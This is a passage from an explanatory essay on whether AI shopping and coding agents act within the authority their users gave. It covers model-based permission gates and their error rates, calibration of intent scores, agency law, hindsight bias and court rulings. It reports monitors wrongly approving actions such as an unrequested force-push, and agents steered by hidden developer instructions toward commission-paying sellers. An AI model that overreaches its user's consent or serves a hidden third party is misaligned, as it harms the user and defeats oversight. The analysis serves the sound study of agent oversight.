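The first step assumes that the system never lets an action do more than the software recorded it as requesting. The second step is the decidable check. The third holds because the software always cuts the current permission back to the user's limit. None of these steps uses the oracle, so the guarantee holds even if the oracle is always wrong. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only an action's effects, not whether the action serves the user's goal. In the Miami example, the $900 limit would hold no matter how badly the language model performed, but the traveler's protection against a bad connection would be only as good as the model.

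Some programmers would rather not depend on a model for these checks. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects that such checks are not deterministic, and he trusts fixed restrictions on files and network connections more. Those restrictions are useful for a coding agent, but they have to specify what they forbid, so they have the same gaps as a mandate.

### How often models misjudge authorization

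Anthropic uses a language model to approve actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the model reviews shell commands and other risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. It has to decide whether the user authorized the action, and an action is not authorized just because it relates to the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches," for example, does not authorize a batch deletion. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

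Anthropic measured how often the model wrongly blocked actions using 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. To measure how often the model wrongly allowed actions, it used 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterward. In most of the wrongly allowed actions that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR," referring to a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the model may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

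In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks involved in running software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but did not fully specify what the agent should act on, how far the effects could spread, or how much risk was acceptable. The Anthropic model evaluated 160 of the resulting actions, and the researchers compared its decisions with the correct answers they had prepared.

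In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested other models on cases with explicit evidence about authority. They wrote 50 scenarios, each presenting the same operation in four situations, two permitted and two forbidden. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation was active but forbidden after someone revoked the delegation. A model that gave the same answer every time would therefore get half the cases wrong. Three security experts independently labeled every case. The final test used 40 of the scenarios, or 160 cases. The researchers also tested three of the models on 1,215 requests from public examples of software access policies, using the policy software to determine the correct answers.

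| Test | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: actions in real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Jing and colleagues: explicit authority, two best systems | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Jing and colleagues: explicit authority, three weaker systems | 6 to 17 of 80 | 8 to 15 of 80 |
| Jing and colleagues: access policies, Qwen3.5-27B | 1 of 448 | 10 of 767 |

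A pass is evidence that an action was wanted only to the extent that wanted actions pass more often than unwanted ones. In the ambiguous cases, the model allowed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and 68.1% of those it should have allowed, so a pass gave almost no information about whether the user had authorized the action. In Anthropic's own figures, 17% of unwanted actions passed, compared with 99.6% of ordinary ones, so a pass was fairly good evidence. But the 17% represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

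Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not see their result as contradicting Anthropic's. Together, the tests suggest that a good model can apply authority that someone has spelled out, but has much more trouble working out what a vague request covers. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models and tasks. None of them measured whether a purchase suited the buyer. The Miami request falls between spelled-out and vague, because it gave a precise price but left out the connection.

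A count of blocked actions can also make a model look more careful than it is. Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its decision and supporting evidence in a set format. In 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, its answer was unusable, so the software blocked the action by default. In one such test, the software stopped most of the blocked forbidden actions because of format failures, not because the model had correctly refused them. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, every decision was usable, but the model still allowed up to six forbidden actions.

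Adding another reviewer may not help much either. When the researchers required a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, to agree with Qwen3.5-27B on the access policies, this removed the one wrong approval but blocked an additional 171 permitted requests.

More context does not always help a model judge purpose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a test of whether five models could distinguish runs in which an agent had completed its task from runs in which it had only appeared to. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen run of one kind above a randomly chosen run of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. None of the models scored above 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification, which was more than the agent itself had received, changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The test measured completion rather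 than authority, but it suggests that sending the verifier the whole conversation would not be enough.

Long tasks also make it harder to judge whether an agent followed its instructions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared language models' judgments of 200 samples of coding agents' work with the majority view of three people. The models agreed closely with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read files properly. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking its actions through long logs.

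People are not a reliable alternative when they have to approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while Anthropic's model blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, although the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. But a model can be much better than an inattentive person at stopping an obvious danger and still be poor at deciding what an instruction like "clean up" covers.

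### Reporting rules and intent separately

Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems stop using the word "verified" for both judgments. A system would report a pass or fail for whether an action followed the rules, and a separate estimate, labeled as uncertain, of how well the action fits the user's intent. For the Miami ticket, the report might be "constraints: pass; estimated fit with your request: 35%."

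A number that nobody can validate may be no better than the word it replaces. Bhatia and Neuman answer that an open estimate at least lets the user see the uncertainty. This is a reasonable answer when the user has time to look, but in an autonomous purchase the user has left, so software has to decide by comparing the number with a cutoff.

They suggest setting the cutoff mainly by how reversible the action is. An agent might need only a modest score to book a ticket that the traveler can cancel for a full refund, but a much higher score to book one that the traveler can't cancel. A cutoff that is too low lets unwanted purchases through, while one that is too high makes the agent stop to ask so often that people begin to approve without reading.

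The estimate also has to reach the software that makes the decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand and a language model that graded its conversations. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two. The grading model had often detected the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but its form had no category for these, and it filed 113 under "brand voice." The software that could fail a conversation never used the grades.

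Passing the score between companies creates another problem. If the company that runs the shopping agent sends the airline and the card company a score of 35%, the recipients can trust it blindly, try to reconstruct it without the conversation, or ask for the conversation and invade the traveler's privacy. Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score is worse than none if the recipient trusts it naively. They would have the sender include a summary of the evidence that does not expose the full conversation, if someone can find a way to produce one, and otherwise leave the score out.

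### Calibrating the estimate

A model's estimates are calibrated if they match what happens over many cases. For example, of the purchases it rates 80% likely to be wanted, about 80% should be. To test this, someone needs to know which purchases were wanted.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows how designers can set a cutoff when they have such labels. The researchers hand-labeled 125 agent actions, 54 of them ambiguous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones from 0 to 100. The researchers then tried different cutoffs and counted the dangerous actions each would let through and the safe ones it would send to a person. A designer can choose the cutoff with the lowest expected loss, or the one that lets no dangerous action through with the fewest false alarms. Both choices depend on the labels being right.

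Bhatia and Neuman argue that there may be no right labels for intent, a problem they call the calibration paradox. Suppose two travelers make the same request, their agents buy the same Miami ticket, and both purchases get the same score. One plane lands early, and the traveler makes the connection and never complains. The other lands late, and the traveler disputes the charge. The records would show one wanted and one unwanted purchase, although the two were no different when the agents paid. If a company tuned its cutoff on complaints, the cutoff would partly reflect whether flights were on time.

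Statistical correction doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei discuss a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for correcting a count made by an unreliable judge:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a model flags 5% of purchases, detects 83% of unwanted ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. The formula gives a true rate of about 5.6%. With the error rates that Ji and colleagues found, a 29.7% detection rate and a 31.9% false-alarm rate, the denominator is slightly negative and the formula is useless. In either case, someone has to measure the error rates first, which requires the same labels.

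Calibrating the score against something observable, such as reviewers' judgments, would partly solve this problem. Independent reviewers could read the traveler's request and the itinerary, without learning what happened on the day, and say whether the ticket was within the request. The three experts who labeled Jing and colleagues' scenarios all agreed on 186 of 200 cases, although they would presumably agree less often about vague requests. After this calibration, a score of 35% would mean that about a third of reviewers would accept the ticket, not that there was a 35% chance that this traveler wanted it.

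## How a tribunal decides what the principal wanted

Reviewers who compare a traveler's request with an itinerary do roughly what a court does when it decides whether an agent had actual authority. US courts can draw on section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, which gives a detailed test for when an agent's belief about the principal's wishes is reasonable.

### The test, clause by clause

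Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free online law textbook, reprints the section's three clauses and adds examples.

Under the first clause, an agent has authority for any action that the principal's "manifestations" designate or imply. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish to the agent. The agent may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. A driver who has agreed to take a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline on the principal's account, but not a gaming system. Authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the manifestations and objectives "when the agent determines how to act."

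The second clause covers how to interpret the manifestations. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning controls, however odd the wording. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context. That context includes the circumstances of which the agent has notice and the agent's fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

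One of the textbook's examples shows why known meaning comes first. Pat, a photographer, authorizes Anne, a business manager, to endorse and deposit checks. From what Pat has said, Anne believes that this doesn't include making agreements that bind Pat in other ways. A magazine publisher then sends a check with a line printed on the back, under which anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Anne endorses and deposits the check. Under the second clause, Anne had no authority to give up Pat's claims, because Anne knew what Pat meant. Software that tested only for endorsing and depositing a check would have allowed the transaction, since Pat's words permitted both acts.

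Under the third clause, the agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must fit what the principal said and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the principal gave the task. An agent can't use a supposed objective to override the instruction. If a traveler asks for a ticket to Denver, the agent may infer that the traveler wants to arrive with a suitcase, but not that the traveler would accept a cheaper ticket to Colorado Springs because they like saving money.

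The tribunal decides what the agent could reasonably have thought the principal wanted, which can differ from what the principal actually wanted. According to an official comment on section 2.02, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), an agent may read instructions from a very different perspective than the principal would. If the agent's reading is mistaken but reasonable, the agent still has authority, so a principal who gives an ambiguous instruction takes the risk of a reasonable misreading.

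### Why the moment of decision matters

Because authority is judged at the moment of decision, the principal's later regret cannot remove it, but a purchase the principal approved in advance can still be unauthorized. According to another comment that Kolt quotes, even an agent with detailed and clear instructions must decide what to do at the time it acts. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree.

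Suppose the traveler signs a mandate on Monday and on Tuesday forwards the agent an email saying that the meeting in Denver is off. The agent buys the ticket on Wednesday. The mandate has not expired and the purchase meets every constraint, but the agent probably no longer has authority. If the traveler had received the email but not shared it, the agent would still have authority, because it would have had no reason to change its plan.

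This is more likely to matter with a 30-day permission under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent than with AP2's one-hour sample mandate.

### "Buy no more horses"

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter, or lead drafter, of the Third Restatement, uses a hypothetical to show how much interpretation a short order can need. The owner of a riding stable tells the stable's manager, "Buy no more horses."

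Then one of the horses dies. If the manager buys another, the stable will have as many horses as before, so it's unclear whether the purchase counts as "one more horse." The answer depends on why the owner gave the order. A replacement fits the order if the owner had complained that the stalls were full, but not if the owner had said that money was short. If the owner gave no reason, the tribunal would ask how a reasonable stable manager would have read the order, given what this manager knew, such as whether the stable had already sold a season of lessons that needed every horse.

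The case is harder when a fine horse comes up for sale at half its usual price and the manager is sure the owner would be delighted. People give orders like this one partly to stop purchases that look attractive at the time, so the low price is not evidence that the owner meant anything other than the order's plain terms. Unless the manager knows more about the owner's reasons, the manager has no authority to buy the horse, even if the stable could resell it at a profit.

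DeMott also argues that literal compliance does not discharge the agent's duties. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, which Kolt also discusses, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows the principal would want. A manager who buys no horses may still fail the owner by not mentioning the bargain, or by letting the lessons collapse for lack of a horse. Sometimes the agent must also ask what an unclear instruction means.

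An agent can also be disloyal while following instructions literally. Kolt quotes DeMott's view that, unless the principal consents, an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities in instructions to benefit itself or a third party. A manager told not to buy horses could lease one from a friend at an inflated rate without breaking the literal order, but no loyal manager would read the order as permitting that. A verifier enforcing "no horse purchases" would allow the lease and block the purchase of the replacement horse, even if the owner was only concerned about the number of stalls.

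### Applying the test to the Miami ticket

Goodwin expects disputes like this one to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the Miami example, the traveler's known manifestations are the four conditions in the mandate, and the evident objective is to reach Denver with a suitcase. Nothing the traveler said about connections gives the agent a known meaning to follow, so the tribunal has to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the request.

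On those facts alone, the case is close, and further facts could settle it either way. Much depends on how likely a passenger was to miss the connection, judged by what someone could have learned before paying. A reasonable person might well take the risk to save $120 if nine passengers in ten make the connection, but if half of them miss it, the saving is a poor reason to choose the ticket, especially for a traveler who was willing to pay up to $900.

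| Fact | Effect on authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The traveler saw the flight times on the approval screen and signed | Strongly supports it | The traveler designated this ticket |
| The traveler had written, "I don't mind a tight connection if it's cheaper" | Supports it | The agent knew the traveler's meaning |
| The traveler had accepted several similar connections before | Supports it | Past conduct is part of the context |
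| The traveler had written, "Never give me less than two hours in Miami" | Defeats it | The agent knew the traveler's meaning |
| The traveler had said the trip was for a wedding that evening, and the next flight to Denver left the following day | Counts against it | Missing the connection would defeat the objective |
| The agent passed over a similar ticket with a longer stop because this one paid its supplier a commission | Counts against it | A loyal agent would not read the request that way |
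| The traveler hates tight connections but never told the agent | None | The traveler conveyed no such wish |
| The plane landed late and the traveler missed the connection | None | It happened after the agent decided |

A tribunal should be careful with evidence from past trips. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide to responsibility for AI agents, suggests that implied authority might arise where a user has repeatedly let an agent perform a category of tasks without intervening. But the parties could disagree about the category. If the earlier connections were all on domestic flights, the traveler never had to clear customs or recheck a bag, so accepting them suggests little about whether the traveler would accept a one-hour connection in Miami. The traveler may also have said nothing about a tight connection because they hadn't noticed it.

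### Deciding without access to the principal's mind

The test largely avoids Bhatia and Neuman's objection that intent has no ground truth. A tribunal only needs to know what the traveler said and did, what else the agent had notice of, and what a reasonable person would have concluded. Messages, past bookings and flight times are ordinary evidence. Even the rule about known meaning depends on evidence of what the agent knew, such as the message about two hours in Miami. A civil court usually only has to find that something is more likely than not.

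The test also gives a consistent answer for the two travelers with identical tickets, though only one complained. If their agents had the same information, either both tickets were authorized or neither was.

The objection still has some force in practice. People can disagree about what is reasonable, and different tribunals will sometimes decide close cases differently. The tribunal also knows how the trip ended, the parties have reasons to slant their accounts, and some of the evidence may be gone.

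### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Either bias could lead a tribunal to hold the missed connection against the agent, even though the rule requires the tribunal to ignore it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether precautions that seem reasonable beforehand look inadequate after an accident. In their case, a city had to decide whether to pay people to tend a bridge in winter as a precaution against flooding. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the people who judged the question before any accident said the city should hire bridge tenders, while 56.9% of those who judged it as jurors after a flood said the city should have hired them.

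Hindsight bias can also affect professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to read the case with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome rated the harm as more foreseeable, which led them to find negligence more often. The judges had only one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold to the same degree for senior judges.

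*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) studied outcome bias in 692 people recruited online. Participants read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that would probably extend his life but kills 8% of patients. The researchers varied whether the patient or his physician chose the operation and whether it succeeded. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the decision was the same.

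Most participants in that study thought the outcome should count, and a tribunal deciding on authority may disagree. But the effect also appeared among those who said it should not count. It was moderate, at 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise because there were few such people. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so a bad outcome made the decision look worse without making most people condemn it.

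In ten further experiments with 2,043 participants, *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) found that people who learned of a harmful outcome, rather than a neutral one, thought the harm had been more probable and were therefore more willing to find negligence and assign blame.

None of these experiments was about an agent's authority. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, covers medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal law. Hindsight bias probably also affects the Miami ticket dispute, which depends on how likely the traveler was to miss the connection, much as negligence depends on how foreseeable an accident was. It should matter much less if the traveler had asked for a layover of at least two hours, because the tribunal would then only have to compare the actual layover with that minimum.

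Travelers who catch their connections rarely dispute the ticket, so tribunals will mainly see the ones who missed them. If hindsight makes those connections look riskier than they were, tribunals will mostly err toward finding bookings unauthorized.

Warning people about the bias does little. Instructions to disregard the outcome have mostly failed with jurors, possibly because jurors usually hear them after the evidence; an earlier warning may work better. According to Palo Alto University, people can reduce the bias by working through how the same facts could have led to a different result. In the Miami case, a tribunal could consider how often the flight from São Paulo lands early and how quickly passengers get through passport control on a good day.

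Oeberst and Goeckenjan also discuss keeping the outcome from an expert witness, who would see only what the defendant could have known. This would be easier for a flight booking than for a famous medical case. An arbitrator could send a travel expert the request, the earlier messages and the itinerary, and ask whether a competent assistant would have bought the ticket, without revealing whether the traveler reached Denver.

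### Self-serving accounts and missing records

The traveler can't win the dispute by insisting, "I never wanted this ticket," because wishes the traveler never conveyed do not count. This removes much of the incentive to lie about private feelings. But the traveler could still claim to have given the agent an instruction about connections, and the company that supplies the agent could deny it. If the traveler typed the request, the record of the conversation would settle the point, though the company usually holds that record and has its own interests.

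Those interests can affect the purchase as well as the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a developer can use instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 one because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. Either purchase would pass the check because both prices are under the user's limit. To learn why the agent chose the more expensive one, a tribunal would need the developer's hidden instructions as well as the user's request.

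An agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a purchase whether or not that reason played any part, and Kolt calls it an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know." An explanation recorded before the purchase is somewhat stronger evidence. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain their plan to users before acting, as well as explaining themselves afterward. Suppose the agent had recorded, before paying, "60 minutes in Miami is tight, but this ticket is $120 under the limit." That might not be a faithful account of how the agent chose, but it would show that the agent had this information when it paid, and nobody could have tailored the record to the dispute.

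Goodwin advises companies that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, and that a voice prompt or a checked box is not enough. Visa now requires companies that offer agentic payments on its network to preserve records and transaction details. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer AI agents to work under documented authorization that the user can revoke, and to keep records of their actions.

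Such records would help most if they covered more than the mandate and the purchase. In the Miami case, the facts that could settle the matter are mostly in a remark from an earlier trip, past bookings, or a mention of a wedding. Keeping all of that for years would improve the evidence but reduce the principal's privacy, because it adds up to a detailed account of the principal's life.

### Applying a test of belief to software

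Section 2.02 of the Restatement was written for agents that can understand and believe things, and the Restatement reserves the word "agent" for persons. In a text on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) calls the term "electronic agent," which one model US statute uses for computer programs, an oxymoron. *AI Agents are not ready* argues more broadly against applying agency law to AI agents. Trainers, hosting companies, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is unclear who the principal is. The software can't fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and the threat of liability can't deter it.

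Legal writers could once avoid the problem of belief by treating a program as a machine that does what its programmer specified. Kolt argues that this description no longer fits AI agents, which interpret vague instructions and can withhold information or deceive. But it remains unclear what such an agent "knows" or "should know."

One solution is to ignore the agent's beliefs and look at the people involved. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the AI agent authorized the conduct. For the Miami ticket, that again means asking how a reasonable person would have read the request. The time at which the software acted would still matter.

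Another approach is to treat the software as if it had beliefs or intentions. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose argument Kolt cites, would ascribe intentions to AI agents and hold their conduct to objective standards, so that the people responsible for software cannot escape liability by arguing that it intended nothing. Desai and Riedl fear that this language encourages people to see software as a legal person, which companies could then blame for their own failures, as Air Canada tried to do with a chatbot. They accept that Ayres and Balkin's real concern is which humans should be responsible, so the disagreement is partly about language. For the Miami ticket, both approaches lead a tribunal to ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the request.

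They leave open what that reader should be assumed to know. A human agent has notice of what someone has told them. Suppose the traveler mentioned the two-hour minimum eight months ago, in a conversation that the company stored but the software did not load when it booked the flight. Few people would accept forgetting as an excuse from a company that had the message on file, even though a human assistant might have forgotten too. The model may also have learned from its training data that passengers collect their bags in Miami, and it could have looked up the usual waiting time in seconds. Holding it to the knowledge of an average person would then be too lenient. A workable rule would treat as known whatever was in the agent's instructions and stored history, along with facts it could easily have checked for a purchase of that size.

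The duty of loyalty is harder to carry over to AI agents, because under the second clause it affects how the agent should read the instruction, and software owes no such duty. To fill this gap, Kolt suggests subjecting AI agents' discretion to an overarching duty of loyalty, and training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they read instructions more cautiously. Desai and Riedl would have developers build loyalty into the training that aligns a model with human values. Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Their proposal would give a tribunal a duty to apply, but the tribunal would still need a human or a company to pay for any breach.

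Christina Lee, another scholar in the same survey, focuses instead on developers. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because they influence an agent while it works for someone else, and would adapt fiduciary duties to account for them. This approach fits the commission example best. A tribunal can find out whether a company told its agent to prefer airlines that paid commissions, even if it can't find out whether the software was disloyal in any ordinary sense. Courts have long experience in deciding what companies knew and intended.

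## Court rulings on acts that the text or the code allowed

Courts were deciding whether a permission that covered an act on paper extended to that act long before AI agents existed. They have not always considered purpose in these rulings. A Maryland court read a very broad document in light of what its owner wanted. But the US Supreme Court refused to let purpose decide whether a police officer had committed a computer crime, and Singapore's highest court upheld automated trades at about 250 times the market price.

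### A power to convey, used to give a house away

*King v. Bankerd* (1985), a Supreme Court of Maryland case, concerned a house that Howard Bankerd owned with his estranged wife, Virginia. In 1968 he "left for the west," and she moved back in. For the next twelve years he paid nothing toward the mortgage, taxes or upkeep. He had signed a power of attorney, a document that appointed Arthur King, a lawyer he knew, to act for him. In 1975 he signed an updated version, sent by King, that let King "convey, grant, bargain and/or sell" the house "on such terms as to him may seem best."

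Two years later Virginia Bankerd, who was nearing retirement, asked King to transfer her husband's share to her. King wrote to her husband at least three times but could not find him. In June 1978 King signed the share over to her without payment, and she then sold the house for $62,500. Her husband sued King.

King's deed would have passed a software check against the 1975 document. It dealt with the right property, a gift is one way to "convey" or "grant" a house, and the document set no minimum price. King cited a Rhode Island decision that had called such words broad enough to include a gift. The Maryland court answered that the remark came from a case about carrying out a will.

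The court upheld an award of $13,555.05 against King. It held that an agent with a broad power of attorney may not give away the principal's property unless the document expressly grants that power, the power follows necessarily from the ones it does grant, or the circumstances show that the parties clearly intended it. The court would not infer the power from general words because a gift is dangerous to the owner. It also reasoned that an agent owes the principal loyalty, and that an unauthorized gift of the principal's house is unlikely to benefit the principal. It added that people who give property away usually choose the recipient themselves.

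Maryland courts read powers of attorney strictly, as granting only what they clearly set out, and give little weight to sweeping phrases. A verifier does the opposite by default and treats an empty price field as allowing any price. The court held that with no price stated, and without clear words or other evidence of intent, King did not have the power to accept a price of zero.

The court also listed a rule that resolves ambiguities against whoever wrote the document or had it written, because that party had the better chance to explain its meaning. Under this rule, a tribunal could read an unclear AP2 mandate against the company that supplied the shopping agent, because the agent drafts the mandate, although the risk of an ambiguous instruction usually falls on the principal. King had likewise sent Bankerd the form, but the court did not base its decision on that.

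King argued that the gift was reasonable because he believed Bankerd had abandoned the house, did not care about it and, at about 69, might even be dead. The court replied that these beliefs explained why King made the gift but were no evidence that Bankerd wanted it. Their letters suggested that he did not. When Bankerd returned the signed form, he joked about outliving his wife and the work King would then have on the property. In his own letter, King had promised to do nothing that would harm Bankerd's interests. Since both letters came before the gift, the court did not need to rely on Bankerd's later objection.

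A 1996 bill in the Maryland General Assembly recited the ruling and proposed to let agents ask a court for permission to make gifts.

The traveler in the Miami example would find it harder to win than Bankerd did. The court thought the evidence against King was so one-sided that no trial was necessary, but the traveler at least received a ticket for the $780. The court also quoted the nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story, who wrote that an agent cannot use a general discretion to justify acts that would defeat the apparent purpose of the power. Booking a connection that the traveler would probably miss fits that description better than booking a merely unpleasant flight.

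### A police search with a valid login

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate for money as part of an FBI sting he didn't know about. He used his valid login to search a police database, although department policy allowed such searches only for law enforcement purposes. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access.

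The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for Van Buren in June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off-limits to them. Van Buren's login gave him access to the database, so his motive did not matter. In the majority opinion, which SCOTUSblog quotes, Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry." Like a verifier's check, it has two possible answers, because a person either can or cannot enter a given part of the system.

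Part of the argument was about the word "so" in the statute, which covers information that a user is "not entitled so to obtain." The government read "so" as covering the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. The majority read it as referring only to obtaining the information through a computer that the person may use. Barrett also worried that the government's reading would make many people criminals. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, her examples included people who embellish an online dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook.

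The government tried to recast the department's policy as a limit on access by distinguishing a rule against using the database for non-police purposes from a rule against using *information from* the database for those purposes. The EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the Court refused to make criminal liability depend on that difference in wording. A footnote left open whether a limit on access can ever come from a contract or policy, or only from technology. The EFF finds the footnote odd because most of the opinion suggests that the limit must be technological.

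Justice Clarence Thomas, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, argued that permission to use someone's property is normally limited to a purpose. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, even though the key works for both. In his view, Van Buren was entitled to the license plate information only when police work called for it. Three of the nine justices would therefore have interpreted a permission according to its purpose even in a criminal case.

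The majority decided only what counts as a crime under one statute, not what an employee owes an employer. The police department could still have disciplined Van Buren, and under the Restatement's test he would have lacked actual authority for the search, because no reasonable officer would think the department wanted a search done in exchange for a bribe. Similarly, if a traveler gives an AI agent access to an email account so that it can find a hotel confirmation, the agent might also read messages from the traveler's doctor. The agent had access to every message, but a tribunal could still find that it had authority to read only some of them.

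### An AI shopping assistant on Amazon

In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a CFAA case about an AI agent. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the AI company Perplexity offers a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

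Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity ran its AI assistant there anyway and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred the assistant from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge relied on an earlier case in which a company had operated on Facebook with users' permission but without Facebook's.

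The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person. The court regarded the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the accused's favor, because Amazon's theory could have exposed users to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10.

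The assistant's users wanted it to shop, although Amazon did not, and nobody in the case claimed that it had gone against the users' wishes. The ruling therefore does not decide what happens when an agent has every technical permission but buys something its principal did not want.

A merchant might still cite the ruling in such a dispute, arguing that if the user is the one visiting the store, the user is also the one buying. The court tried to prevent such extensions. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims. The result also depended on how Perplexity had built the product, and it might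 be different for an agent that contacts an airline directly from its supplier's servers.

Treating the assistant as the user's tool can also leave the user exposed. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks how the decision affects Perplexity's customers. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

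### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is closer to an autonomous purchase, because software agreed to the trades without human review. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. On April 19, 2017, that program sold about 309 units of Ethereum for about 3,092 bitcoin, though they were worth only about 12 bitcoin at the going rate.

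It took several failures to reach this price:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders.
2. By Quoine's estimate, this program had accounted for about 98% of the standing offers that kept the market going. Over six days, the exchange gradually ran short of offers.
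3. The exchange's software concluded from the thin market that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. To close their positions, it automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's program also had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It switched to a fallback of 10 bitcoin per unit, which its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code. When these became the cheapest offers left, the exchange matched them with the customers' orders.

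Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was "irreversible." Quoine cited a notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value," but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract.

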